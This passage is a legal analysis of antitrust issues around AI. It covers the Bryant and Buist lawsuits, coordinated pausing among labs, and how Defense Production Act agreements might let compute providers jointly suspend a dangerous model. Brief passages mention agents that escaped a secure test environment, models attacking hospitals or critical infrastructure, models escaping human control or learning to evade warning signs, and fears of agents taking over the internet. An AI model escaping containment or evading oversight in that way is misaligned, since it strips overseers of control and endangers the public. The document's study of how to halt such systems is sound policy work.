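| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | $0.10 | $0.40 |

Browne got 136 by dividing the price of o1 Pro by the price of o3-mini, which is also an OpenAI model. OpenAI sold both while Microsoft was allegedly keeping it short of chips, so the ratio is weak evidence that Microsoft held OpenAI's prices above everyone else's. The lawyers said that o3-mini needed less computing power, and that its low price was misleading because its best setting used many more tokens.

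Remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were better evidence. In October 2024 he said that a lack of computing capacity was delaying products. In February 2025 OpenAI first offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and Altman blamed a shortage of graphics processors. A month later OpenAI limited how many images users could make, for the same reason.

These remarks show that OpenAI was short of chips, but so were many other AI companies, and OpenAI already had some capacity from Oracle. The two episodes in 2025 also came after Microsoft had replaced its exclusivity with the right of first refusal, and they fell outside the period for which the subscribers sought antitrust damages, which ended on 1 February 2025.

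Plaintiffs would have much less trouble proving the cause of a joint suspension. Each provider would have a record of when it switched off the lab's machines, and users would lose the service at about the same time.

### Microsoft's answers

Microsoft filed two motions in December 2025. It called the case devoid of fact and economic sense and accused the subscribers of trying to dodge the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The subscribers opposed both motions in January (Koenig, 2026, *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*).

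The subscribers' own figures give some support to the point about economic sense. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and took 20 percent of its revenue, so it made money whenever ChatGPT gained a subscriber. If Microsoft was trying to hold ChatGPT back to help Copilot, it had little success. The subscribers' lawyers cited two estimates from the summer of 2025. One gave ChatGPT about 83 percent of the market and Copilot about 5 percent, and the other gave them about 60 and 14 percent. The lawyers anticipated the objection and argued that Microsoft had sacrificed long-term profit from OpenAI to keep ChatGPT from surpassing Copilot.

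At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft argued that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative, according to Miller (2026), in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*. According to TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'*, Microsoft said that the subscribers had bought ChatGPT from OpenAI, which alone set the price, and that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI concerned cloud services, a different market from the consumer AI they complained about.

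A mismatch of this kind can lead a court to dismiss a claim. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed two news publishers' claims against Google, partly because the publishers had not shown that they took part in the market they said Google had restrained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026).

One of Microsoft's lawyers told Judge P. Casey Pitts, "This is not a horizontal per se illegal agreement." A horizontal agreement is one between competitors. Microsoft argued that the clause was a term between a seller and a buyer, and courts usually judge exclusive supply contracts under the rule of reason. Google and Amazon could not make that argument about an agreement with each other to suspend a lab, since they compete in renting out chips and selling AI models.

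As a fallback if the case continued, Microsoft invoked equitable estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from relying on a contract while avoiding its arbitration clause. Microsoft had not signed the contract in question, OpenAI's terms of use. Pitts said it was unclear to him why he would have to consider the subscribers' agreement with OpenAI at all.

He later refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The word "trimmed" suggests that part of the suit survived, perhaps the California-law claims.

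How much the dismissal protects other compute providers depends on which of Microsoft's objections defeated the claim. If the subscribers lost because they could not show that Microsoft had caused the shortage, the ruling does little to protect providers that have openly cut off a lab's computing power. It protects them much more if the subscribers lost because a chatbot's users are too far removed from a contract for computing power. The arbitration ruling is bad for providers either way, because they may be unable to rely on a lab's terms of use to keep its users out of court.

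### Could the users of a halted lab sue?

Federal antitrust law generally awards damages for an overcharge only to buyers who bought directly from a firm that broke the law. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), where the state could not recover from makers of concrete blocks because it had bought finished buildings from contractors. The ChatGPT subscribers could argue that they met this requirement because they had bought directly from OpenAI, which was a party to the contract they were challenging.

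If a lab's providers jointly suspended it, its users could not give that answer, because they would have bought from the victim of the agreement. A judge might prefer that the lab itself bring the claim.

The Supreme Court let a plaintiff in a position similar to that of a lab's users sue in *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982). Carol McCready's health insurer had refused to pay for her sessions with a psychologist, allegedly as part of a conspiracy with psychiatrists against psychologists. She was not the target, but the Court held that refusing to pay patients like her was how the conspirators hurt the psychologists. A lab's users would have to argue that their loss was just as closely tied to the boycott. The providers could reply that they had acted on the lab's machines and that the users suffered only the consequences.

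Businesses that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft might have a simpler case, because where the cloud provider is the seller, they deal directly with one of the firms that agreed on the suspension. Sales through the three clouds bring in a large part of Anthropic's revenue, so this is a sizable group of customers.

Other users would still have some options. *Illinois Brick* limits damages, but courts have generally let indirect buyers ask for an order to stop the violation. Many states, including California, also let them claim damages under state antitrust law.

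Subscribers would lose modest sums in fees during a short halt. ChatGPT had 15.5 million paying subscribers at the end of 2024. If each had lost three days of a $20 monthly subscription, damages would have been about $31 million, or $93 million after trebling. Business customers could claim much more if they lost sales while the model was down.

Another group of subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Competitors sue as well. In July, Elon Musk won an order that could lead a court to consider his antitrust claims over the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft, although the judge has been sceptical (Swift and Wilts, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, 2026). Musk's company SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic while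 developing a rival model, so it could face the same accusation that the *Bryant* subscribers made against Microsoft.

### When the supplier sells a chatbot too

The subscribers' lawyers had to describe Microsoft's motive before they could obtain its internal documents. They pointed to the launch of Copilot and quoted memos from 1993 and 1994, more than twenty years before OpenAI was founded, in which Microsoft executives discussed how technology companies gain an early lead and lose it.

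A lab suing Amazon over a suspension would eventually get more recent evidence, such as messages sent in the days before the suspension. The lab would also want to know what Amazon had done with the chips. If Amazon switched off Claude and used the same machines to serve its own model the next morning, a jury could easily conclude that the safety concern was a pretext. Amazon could lower that risk by leaving the machines idle until the suspension ended, or by renting them to customers that do not sell AI models. It could also keep the people who sell its own models out of the decision.

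Microsoft could point to a bargain in which OpenAI accepted exclusivity in exchange for a large investment. A supplier that builds expensive data centres for one customer also has an ordinary business reason to want that customer's loyalty. Providers that cut off a lab against its will would have only the emergency as a justification, so the evidence for that emergency would matter a great deal.

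The providers' restriction would also be much shorter than Microsoft's exclusivity, which lasted more than five years. A shortage that lasts for years can change which products people use and what they pay, but a three-day halt probably cannot if the lab's customers come back afterwards to the same service at the same price.

That difference would shrink with time. If the providers kept the lab offline for months after its engineers fixed the fault, the lab's users could argue that an emergency measure had become a restriction on a competitor's output. Each provider would do better to restore service as soon as its own checks showed the danger had passed, because an agreement on when to resume would be another agreement about supply.

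## Buist v. Anthropic: the lawsuit over an agreed AI slowdown

In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their models more slowly. Unlike the *Bryant* subscribers, who blamed a supplier for holding ChatGPT back, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* blame the labs themselves. Google and SpaceX also rent computing power to Anthropic, so the case involves two of the companies that might one day have to cut off a lab's access to it.

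### From the essay to the lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to build its own successors and that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack, and thought such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

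He proposed three steps:

- Each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
- Labs in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

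Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all replied in public that day, and Huamani describes all three as agreeing. Press accounts date Altman's reply differently, apparently because he replied twice. On 12 September he said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then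 confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The four subscribers sued on 18 September in the federal court for Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They ask for a jury trial, treble damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. The case appears to be at an early stage, since press coverage after September mentions no ruling on whether it can go ahead.

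In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described his second step a little differently, as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and called the steps Anthropic had already taken "voluntary and unilateral". That wording suits Anthropic's defense in this lawsuit, whether or not lawyers chose it.

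### An agreement made in the open

The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. According to Stan, they rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake.

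They also accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all four may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the labs replace competition with an agreement among themselves.

Companies can make an illegal agreement in public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all eight by name. He wanted them to make cheaper cinemas charge more for films that had already played at his. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy even without evidence that they had discussed the letter with each other, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and took part in it.

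The FTC has even acted against public proposals that nobody accepted. On a 2004 call with investors, the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, set out terms for ending a price war with its only major rival. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting its rival to collude, and the company settled in 2006. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the statute the FTC used, so the *Buist* subscribers have to prove an actual agreement.

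### Is slower progress a limit on output?

The plaintiffs' best argument is that the alleged slowdown is an output restriction, which a court could condemn per se.

Applying that rule to the speed of improvement is unusual. The labs are not accused of serving fewer customers or answering fewer questions. But Claude subscribers are partly paying for whatever Anthropic releases next, and competition is a large part of why the next model arrives quickly. An agreement to slow development could therefore harm subscribers even if the current service stayed the same.

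The US Justice Department made a similar argument in 1969, when it accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting they had broken the law, so no court ruled on the argument. Their alleged agreement had also delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas the labs could say that theirs would help protect the public by giving safety research time to catch up.

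Both sides can quote Amodei's essay. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that companies would use the time to make their models safe and let evaluators check them. That sounds like a safety standard, which competitors can often lawfully write together. But he also wrote that coordination would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That wording helps the plaintiffs, because antitrust law is meant to preserve companies' fear of losing customers to a faster rival.

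Even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for the labs to use safety as a defense. They might argue that common tests help customers compare models, or that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. Those arguments would support shared standards more easily than an agreed slowdown.

### Did the labs agree to anything?

Agreeing with a rival is different from promising to do what he suggests. Altman's first reply committed OpenAI to outside evaluators, a step Anthropic was taking regardless of what anyone else did. A lab can let in evaluators without slowing down. The four executives' reported statements don't specify how much the labs would slow down or when they would start.

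The talks that Lehane confirmed are better evidence, but they may have had nothing to do with pace. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists several other things labs might work on together, including safety tests and reports of near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic had already evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise. Lehane also did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to depend much more on Musk's public reply.

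The plaintiffs also point to a July 2026 statement by senior employees of several labs, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to a ChatGPT analysis published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, the complaint also alleges a working group that had operated since July. A chatbot's summary is weak authority for that allegation, but if the group existed, its agendas and messages would probably matter more than anything the executives posted online.

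Under *Twombly*, the subscribers must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand those messages. Besides similar behaviour, they can point to an explicit proposal, friendly replies and private talks, but they have little sign that anybody slowed down. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had changed their terms, whereas the subscribers sued six days after the essay, before the labs' conduct could show whether they were following a common plan.

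A later slowdown would strengthen the case, partly because of what Anthropic has already written. Felstead quotes a mid-2026 essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, and that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". A pause that makes sense only if competitors join in would count as a plus factor.

Even then, each lab might have its own reason to stop. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI would want to investigate that escape regardless of what Google was doing. If Google had paused on the same day without an incident of its own, its decision would have been harder to explain.

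### Has anyone lost anything?

The subscribers say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. On the day they sued, however, they had the same models they would have had without Amodei's essay. To win damages, they would have to prove an actual loss, probably by estimating how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become if the executives had said nothing. The *Bryant* subscribers at least had a supply contract that had been in force for years, and prices to compare.

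The plaintiffs have a better chance of getting an order to stop the agreement. Federal law lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against a threatened loss, so they would not have to wait for models to fall behind.

The *Buist* plaintiffs are in one respect better placed than the *Bryant* subscribers, who sued Microsoft even though it had not sold them ChatGPT. The *Buist* plaintiffs bought their subscriptions from the companies they accuse, in the market that the alleged agreement would affect. However, OpenAI has a defence that Microsoft lacked. As a party to its own terms of use, it can try to enforce their arbitration clause directly.

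### Is asking for a waiver a sign of guilt?

Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence of "consciousness of antitrust risk". They argue that by asking whether coordination was lawful, the companies showed they understood that they were coordinating. The plaintiffs use Altman's remark about not waiting to argue that the companies intended to go ahead anyway.

The complaint is probably weakest where it treats Amodei's request for permission to hold certain conversations as evidence of guilt. The request suggests he thought the labs should not have those conversations yet. Companies often ask for legal clarity about things they are allowed to do, especially when a mistake could cost them treble damages. If a court treated such requests as proof of guilt, careful companies would stop asking.

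Altman's remark is more awkward for OpenAI, but it is ambiguous. Huamani quotes him saying that OpenAI did not need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Altman had just welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety requirements. Letting in evaluators would be one way to begin that work, and it would need no exemption.

The point may also matter less than the plaintiffs hope. In a civil case under Section 1, they do not have to show that the companies knew they were breaking the law, and even if they did show it, they would still have to prove an agreement. The point would help them mainly if a judge were unsure what the talks were for.

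The plaintiffs' claim that no waiver exists is stronger. Congress has not exempted these talks from antitrust law, and a bill that would do so is politically contested.

### Designs for a coordinated pause

Researchers had studied the legal problem for years before anyone sued. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined how European competition law might apply to fourteen ways AI companies could cooperate. One was OpenAI's "assist clause", a promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Hua and Belfield recognised that keeping such a promise could mean effectively shutting the business down. They were fairly optimistic that careful design could keep most cooperation lawful, but warned that legal uncertainty might deter companies from cooperating even if no regulator ever acted.

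Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a more detailed plan for stopping in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Suppose a lab tests a new model and finds that it can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the plan, the lab pauses work on that model. The other labs are told and pause work on similar models while researchers study the danger and find ways to reduce it. All the labs resume work once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

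Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a lab to pause. Felstead thinks the antitrust risk rises with the strength of the labs' commitment to each other.

| Version | What makes a lab pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor that also tests the other labs' models | Easier to defend than a pact, but still similar to a coordinated restraint |
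| Formal pact | Its promise to the other labs | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal duty | A statute | Largely disappears |

Each lab signs a contract only with the shared auditor, but when one lab's model fails a test, the other labs have to stop work too. Felstead thinks this still works much like a restraint among competitors. *Silver* supports this view, since the members' boycott was collective even though each had made a separate promise to the Exchange.

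A voluntary pause is the legally safest kind but may be the least useful in practice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

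A lab that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers and researchers. It will therefore want a firm promise from the others, a way to check that they have stopped, and some penalty if they have not. Anthropic has similarly said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Felstead points out that these features also prove the existence and terms of an agreement. A plaintiff who found them written down would need almost no other evidence. The arrangement closely resembles a price-fixing cartel, whose members can also gain by secretly undercutting the rest. The cartel therefore needs to watch its members and punish cheats, as the dress manufacturers' Guild did with inspectors and fines.

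Outside evaluators could run into this difficulty. If Anthropic hires METR to inspect its work and publishes the results, it has made no agreement with Google. But Amodei calls evaluators the key to making "any pacing commitments" verifiable. If the labs later agreed on a speed limit, the evaluators inside each lab would check that everyone kept to it.

A lab can reduce the risk by making its promise to somebody other than its competitors. It could announce a firm, verifiable commitment not to train a model past a certain level until the model passes a particular test, even if a rival goes ahead. But labs have shown little interest in such promises, for the reason Anthropic gave about the front-runner.

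The government can provide for a pause that the labs cannot safely promise each other. Felstead suggests that, without a statute, the Justice Department and the FTC should issue new guidelines explaining when a pause would fall under the rule of reason, though guidelines would not stop subscribers from suing.

### Slowing yourself or stopping someone else

Labs that agree to slow down restrict their own output, but compute providers that agree to suspend a lab restrict another company's output, and the law treats that as a group boycott.

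An advantage of an agreed slowdown is that nobody is cut off. Each lab joins willingly and can leave, and no company is put out of business. But the slowdown would affect every customer of every participating lab, possibly for years. It would also protect each lab from competition with the others while it lasted, and could save them a great deal of money on computing power. Apart from the safety motive, it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary cartel.

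A joint suspension can be much narrower than an agreed slowdown. Providers might stop one model for three days because it was attacking hospitals, while the rest of the industry kept competing. They would lose money, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has been less ready to condemn boycotts per se than plain limits on output. A short emergency suspension is therefore probably easier to defend than an open-ended slowdown, at least if the providers do not sell models of their own.

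A joint suspension is also more likely than an agreed slowdown to end in an expensive lawsuit. The *Buist* subscribers can only speculate about the models they might have had, whereas a suspended lab could show a judge the revenue it lost for each hour it was offline. If the suspension dragged on and the providers sold rival models, they would lose most of their legal advantage, because removing a competitor against its will is worse than agreeing with it to go slower.

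Google and SpaceX could be accused of both kinds of agreement. Google, which develops Gemini, and SpaceX, which develops Grok, are alleged to have agreed with Anthropic on a slowdown. They also supply a large share of the machines Anthropic would use if it decided to go faster. Amazon and Microsoft are not defendants in *Buist*.

Suppose Google and SpaceX suspended Anthropic's largest training run next spring because they thought Anthropic was moving too fast to be safe. The subscribers would argue that the two companies were enforcing the slowdown, and that control over Anthropic's computing power gave the alleged cartel its means of punishment. Even a provider's ordinary records could look suspicious, because the amount of computing power Anthropic uses can indicate how fast it is building its next model.

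Google and SpaceX would be in a stronger position if they suspended Anthropic for a reason unrelated to pace, such as an attack on other customers. A jury would also ask whether the companies would have switched off their own models, Gemini and Grok, for the same conduct.

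## The pandemic agreements of 2020: cover from US agencies

In the spring of 2020 American hospitals were running short of masks and gloves, and the federal government wanted competing suppliers to work together to find more. Britain relaxed its competition law by ministerial order, while the United States relied mostly on powers its agencies already had. The Justice Department told companies within days whether it planned to sue them, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later set up a formal agreement that gave participants a defence in court. Compute providers could seek either kind of cover for a joint suspension, but neither would suit one well, because a suspension would reduce supply and officials in 2020 were trying to increase it.

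### An answer within a week

The Justice Department uses business review letters to tell companies whether it intends to challenge conduct they propose. In March 2020 it announced a faster procedure for the pandemic, which it ran with the FTC. The agencies promised to resolve requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving the information they needed.

McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein, five competing distributors of medical supplies, asked for "urgent help" on 30 March. They received an approval letter from the Department of Justice on 4 April, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Justice Approves Cooperation Among US Healthcare Competitors That Distribute PPE*.

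The distributors proposed to help FEMA find new suppliers, watch for shortages and send equipment to the places with the worst outbreaks. One project, Airbridge, used government-organised flights to bring in supplies much faster than ships could. FEMA officials directed most of the work, and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers often watched it. For calls that no official could join, the companies promised not to use the collaboration to raise prices or reduce output. If an agency wanted sensitive business information, the companies would try to give it only to that agency. They also promised to end the collaboration once the emergency was over.

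The Department of Justice (2020) replied that most of this raised no antitrust concern. Antitrust law does not apply to federal agencies, and courts have extended that immunity to private companies if an agreement with an agency, or a clear federal policy, compels them to collaborate and an agency supervises them. For example, the Department cited *Byers v. Intuit* (2010), in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim that tax-software companies had broken the law by limiting free tax filing under their agreement with the Internal Revenue Service. For cooperation outside FEMA's supervision, the Department applied the rule of reason and concluded that getting scarce supplies to hospitals faster far outweighed any harm.

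Compute providers could not make the distributors' main promise, because a suspension deliberately reduces output. A letter from May 2020 came a little closer to their situation. In it, the Justice Department told the National Pork Producers Council that it would not challenge a plan to coordinate the killing of pigs that closed slaughterhouses could not take. But farmers had no buyers for those pigs, while a suspended lab would still be willing to pay for all the chips it could no longer use.

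*Byers* might be more useful to the providers, because the tax-software companies had restricted a service and still won. If the Commerce Department signed an agreement requiring Google, Amazon and SpaceX to suspend a particular model, and then supervised them, the providers could argue that the restriction was the government's. They would need to show that the department had the power to make the agreement. FEMA's power came from disaster-relief law, and no comparable statute covers closing an AI lab's accounts.

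### What a letter does not cover

The Department described its letter as a statement of its "current enforcement intention", good for one year and only if the companies had told the truth. The letter did not change the law, bind a court or stop anyone else from suing.

The Department's letter would mainly protect compute providers from prosecution, which was already unlikely. It would do almost nothing to reduce their largest risk, a private lawsuit. A lab could sue for treble damages as soon as it was suspended, whatever the Department had promised. The providers could show the letter to the judge, who might find its reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

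Five days is very fast for an antitrust review but far too slow if a model is already attacking hospitals, so providers would have to submit their plan before anything went wrong. They could not safely act first and seek review afterwards, because the Department normally refuses to review conduct that has already begun. It made an exception for the distributors, some of whose work was already under way. The seven-day target was a temporary pandemic measure, and ordinary reviews can take months.

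The Department would find it harder to write a similar letter today, because it assessed the distributors' looser cooperation under the 2000 collaboration guidelines, which it has since withdrawn. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry with the FTC into new guidance, but none appears to have come of it so far. Felstead and many of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's specialists want guidance on agreements to slow AI down.

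New guidelines could make a business review letter easier to predict, and a judge might consider them, but they would not stop private suits either.

### How a voluntary agreement works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get what it needed from private industry. Section 708 of the Act lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" under government supervision. The U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

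1. The President finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. The President can then consult industry about an agreement or delegate that job to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. The official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval.
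2. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings that the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a word-for-word transcript.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also find, in writing, that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably do the job.
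4. The participants can adopt "plans of action", which set out how they will carry out the agreement. Each plan needs the same certification and finding.
5. A federal employee attends the participants' meetings, and the participants keep records that officials can inspect. The Attorney General or the official in charge can end the agreement at any time.

An agreement lasts five years unless officials renew it.

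Setting up a pandemic agreement in 2020 took much longer than getting a business review letter. On 27 March President Trump delegated his powers over pandemic agreements to the Secretary of Health and Human Services and the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA. FEMA's agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August, nearly five months later. FEMA adopted the first plan of action, for protective equipment, in December.

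The participants got much better protection in return. Section 708 gives them a defence to civil and criminal cases, including private suits, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. If Amazon and Google suspended a lab under an approved agreement, they could use the defence against the lab's claim for treble damages.

The providers would have to prove that they had followed the rules, that the suspension was within the scope of the agreement or plan, and that the government had "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. Approval without later supervision would not be enough. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the participants acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws", so a lab would look for messages suggesting that Google had used the emergency to win customers for Gemini.

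Section 708 also provides a defence to breach of contract claims if carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency was the predominant cause of the breach. The defence could matter a great deal to Amazon if its contract with Anthropic gives it fewer grounds for suspension than its public terms do. Amazon would still have to limit the damage as far as possible, which might mean preserving Anthropic's files and keeping unaffected services running.

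### Is the Act still in force?

A series of short extensions has kept the Defense Production Act in force into early December 2026, but most of it is due to expire on 11 December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then changed that date to 11 December and left the rest of the Act as it was. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September.

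Another short extension looks likely. Trapnell reported on 30 November that lawmakers were discussing a stopgap into February or March (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A separate bill would amend the Act and renew it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

Section 708 would survive even if Congress missed the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the expiry date does not apply to it or to section 707, which protects companies that obey orders under the Act. But in a lapse the President would lose the power to issue most new orders, and the Act's definition of "national defense" would expire while section 708 continued to use the term. A cautious company might not want to sign a new agreement until Congress had fixed that.

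### Would suspending a lab count as national defence?

The Act defines national defence broadly, covering homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, as well as military production. Congress has widened the definition over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, and presidents have used the Act for purposes including clean energy and mining. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to the Act to increase the production of petrol and diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

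The finding that starts the section 708 procedure can be made quickly. Trump made one in almost exactly the statute's words in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 about munitions and supply chains, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. He could write a similar memorandum about AI models that attack computer networks, and a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess him.

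It is less clear whether companies can use a voluntary agreement to withhold something. Until 2009, section 708 covered agreements that helped defence through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". A plan to turn off a customer's machines would have fitted that wording badly. In 2009 Congress replaced the wording with a simpler purpose, to "help provide for the national defense", which does not require anybody to produce more.

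The operative text counts most, and it is broad enough to include a suspension. A lab could still point out that the section's heading mentions expanding supply, and the FTC describes these agreements as a way to solve "production and distribution problems". The providers would have the strongest case for suspending a model that was attacking power companies, because protecting critical infrastructure is part of the definition. They would have more trouble justifying the suspension of a training run that had hurt nobody, though the President only has to find that conditions "may" pose a threat. A plan to slow down a lab because it was progressing too quickly would be the hardest to defend.

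The Attorney General would also have to explain why a less restrictive arrangement would not work, such as each provider suspending the lab on its own or the government ordering each provider to do so. The Attorney General might answer that the lab could move its model between clouds before providers acting separately had all suspended it. The lack of a specific federal power to halt a running AI system would support that answer.

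### Signing in advance and acting within hours

Companies can sign a voluntary agreement before an emergency. The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that agree to make vessels available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. A separate part of the U.S. Code also provides antitrust immunity for standing agreements on international energy emergencies.

Compute providers could use the same approach. Their agreement might cover AI models that attack critical infrastructure. A plan of action could list the evidence an official needs before calling for a suspension, the machines each provider must turn off, and the time limit for turning them back on. The approvals and public notices could happen months in advance. If a model escaped human control, the official would check the evidence and notify every provider, and each would carry out its part of the plan.

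The providers would do well to avoid needing a meeting that night, because section 708 requires a federal employee to attend any meeting to carry out the plan, and the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress must receive written notice beforehand. An official could email those notices, but someone authorised to send them would have to be awake. The government can close a meeting on sensitive subjects and announce it up to ten days afterwards. It can also keep some material, such as classified information and trade secrets, out of the public record. This would help if publishing the exact warning signs would teach a lab or its model how to avoid them.

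Section 708 would probably be too slow if the providers had not prepared a plan. It does have a shortcut for events that damage or destroy critical infrastructure. If the President personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary, the official in charge can skip the early consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC. The agreement would still need the final certification and the Attorney General's finding.

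A standing agreement would also cover only the providers that joined it. SpaceX could refuse to sign, and Anthropic could move its work there. The participants must be "reasonably representative" of the industry, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to invite specialist clouds. Each extra member would leave one fewer provider to move work to, but the official would have another company to reach during the night.

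Section 708 does not entitle Anthropic to a hearing before its suspension. "Interested persons" can submit written views while officials and companies draft an agreement, so Anthropic could comment on the general plan, but it might not learn of a particular suspension until its machines stopped. The providers could write a quick appeals process into the plan, which would make mistakes easier to correct and give a judge less reason to suspect the providers' motives.

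### When officials approve but do not order

In an emergency, an official might telephone the providers and urge them to act. The Supreme Court considered such encouragement in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). During the Depression, large oil companies had propped up petrol prices in the Midwest by buying surplus fuel from small refiners. The oil companies said federal officials had encouraged efforts to stabilise prices and knew about the purchases.

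The Court upheld the companies' criminal convictions. It held that they would have had no immunity even if government employees had "winked at" the buying programmes or tacitly approved them. An earlier recovery law had let officials exempt industry plans from antitrust law, but the Court held that only the formal approval specified in that law would suffice, and the companies had never obtained it. The Court added that approval under that law could not have protected purchases made after the law ended.

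That reasoning weakens the position of providers that rely on an informal phone call. Congress set out a procedure for voluntary agreements in section 708, and a court could easily conclude that companies must follow it to get the section's protection.

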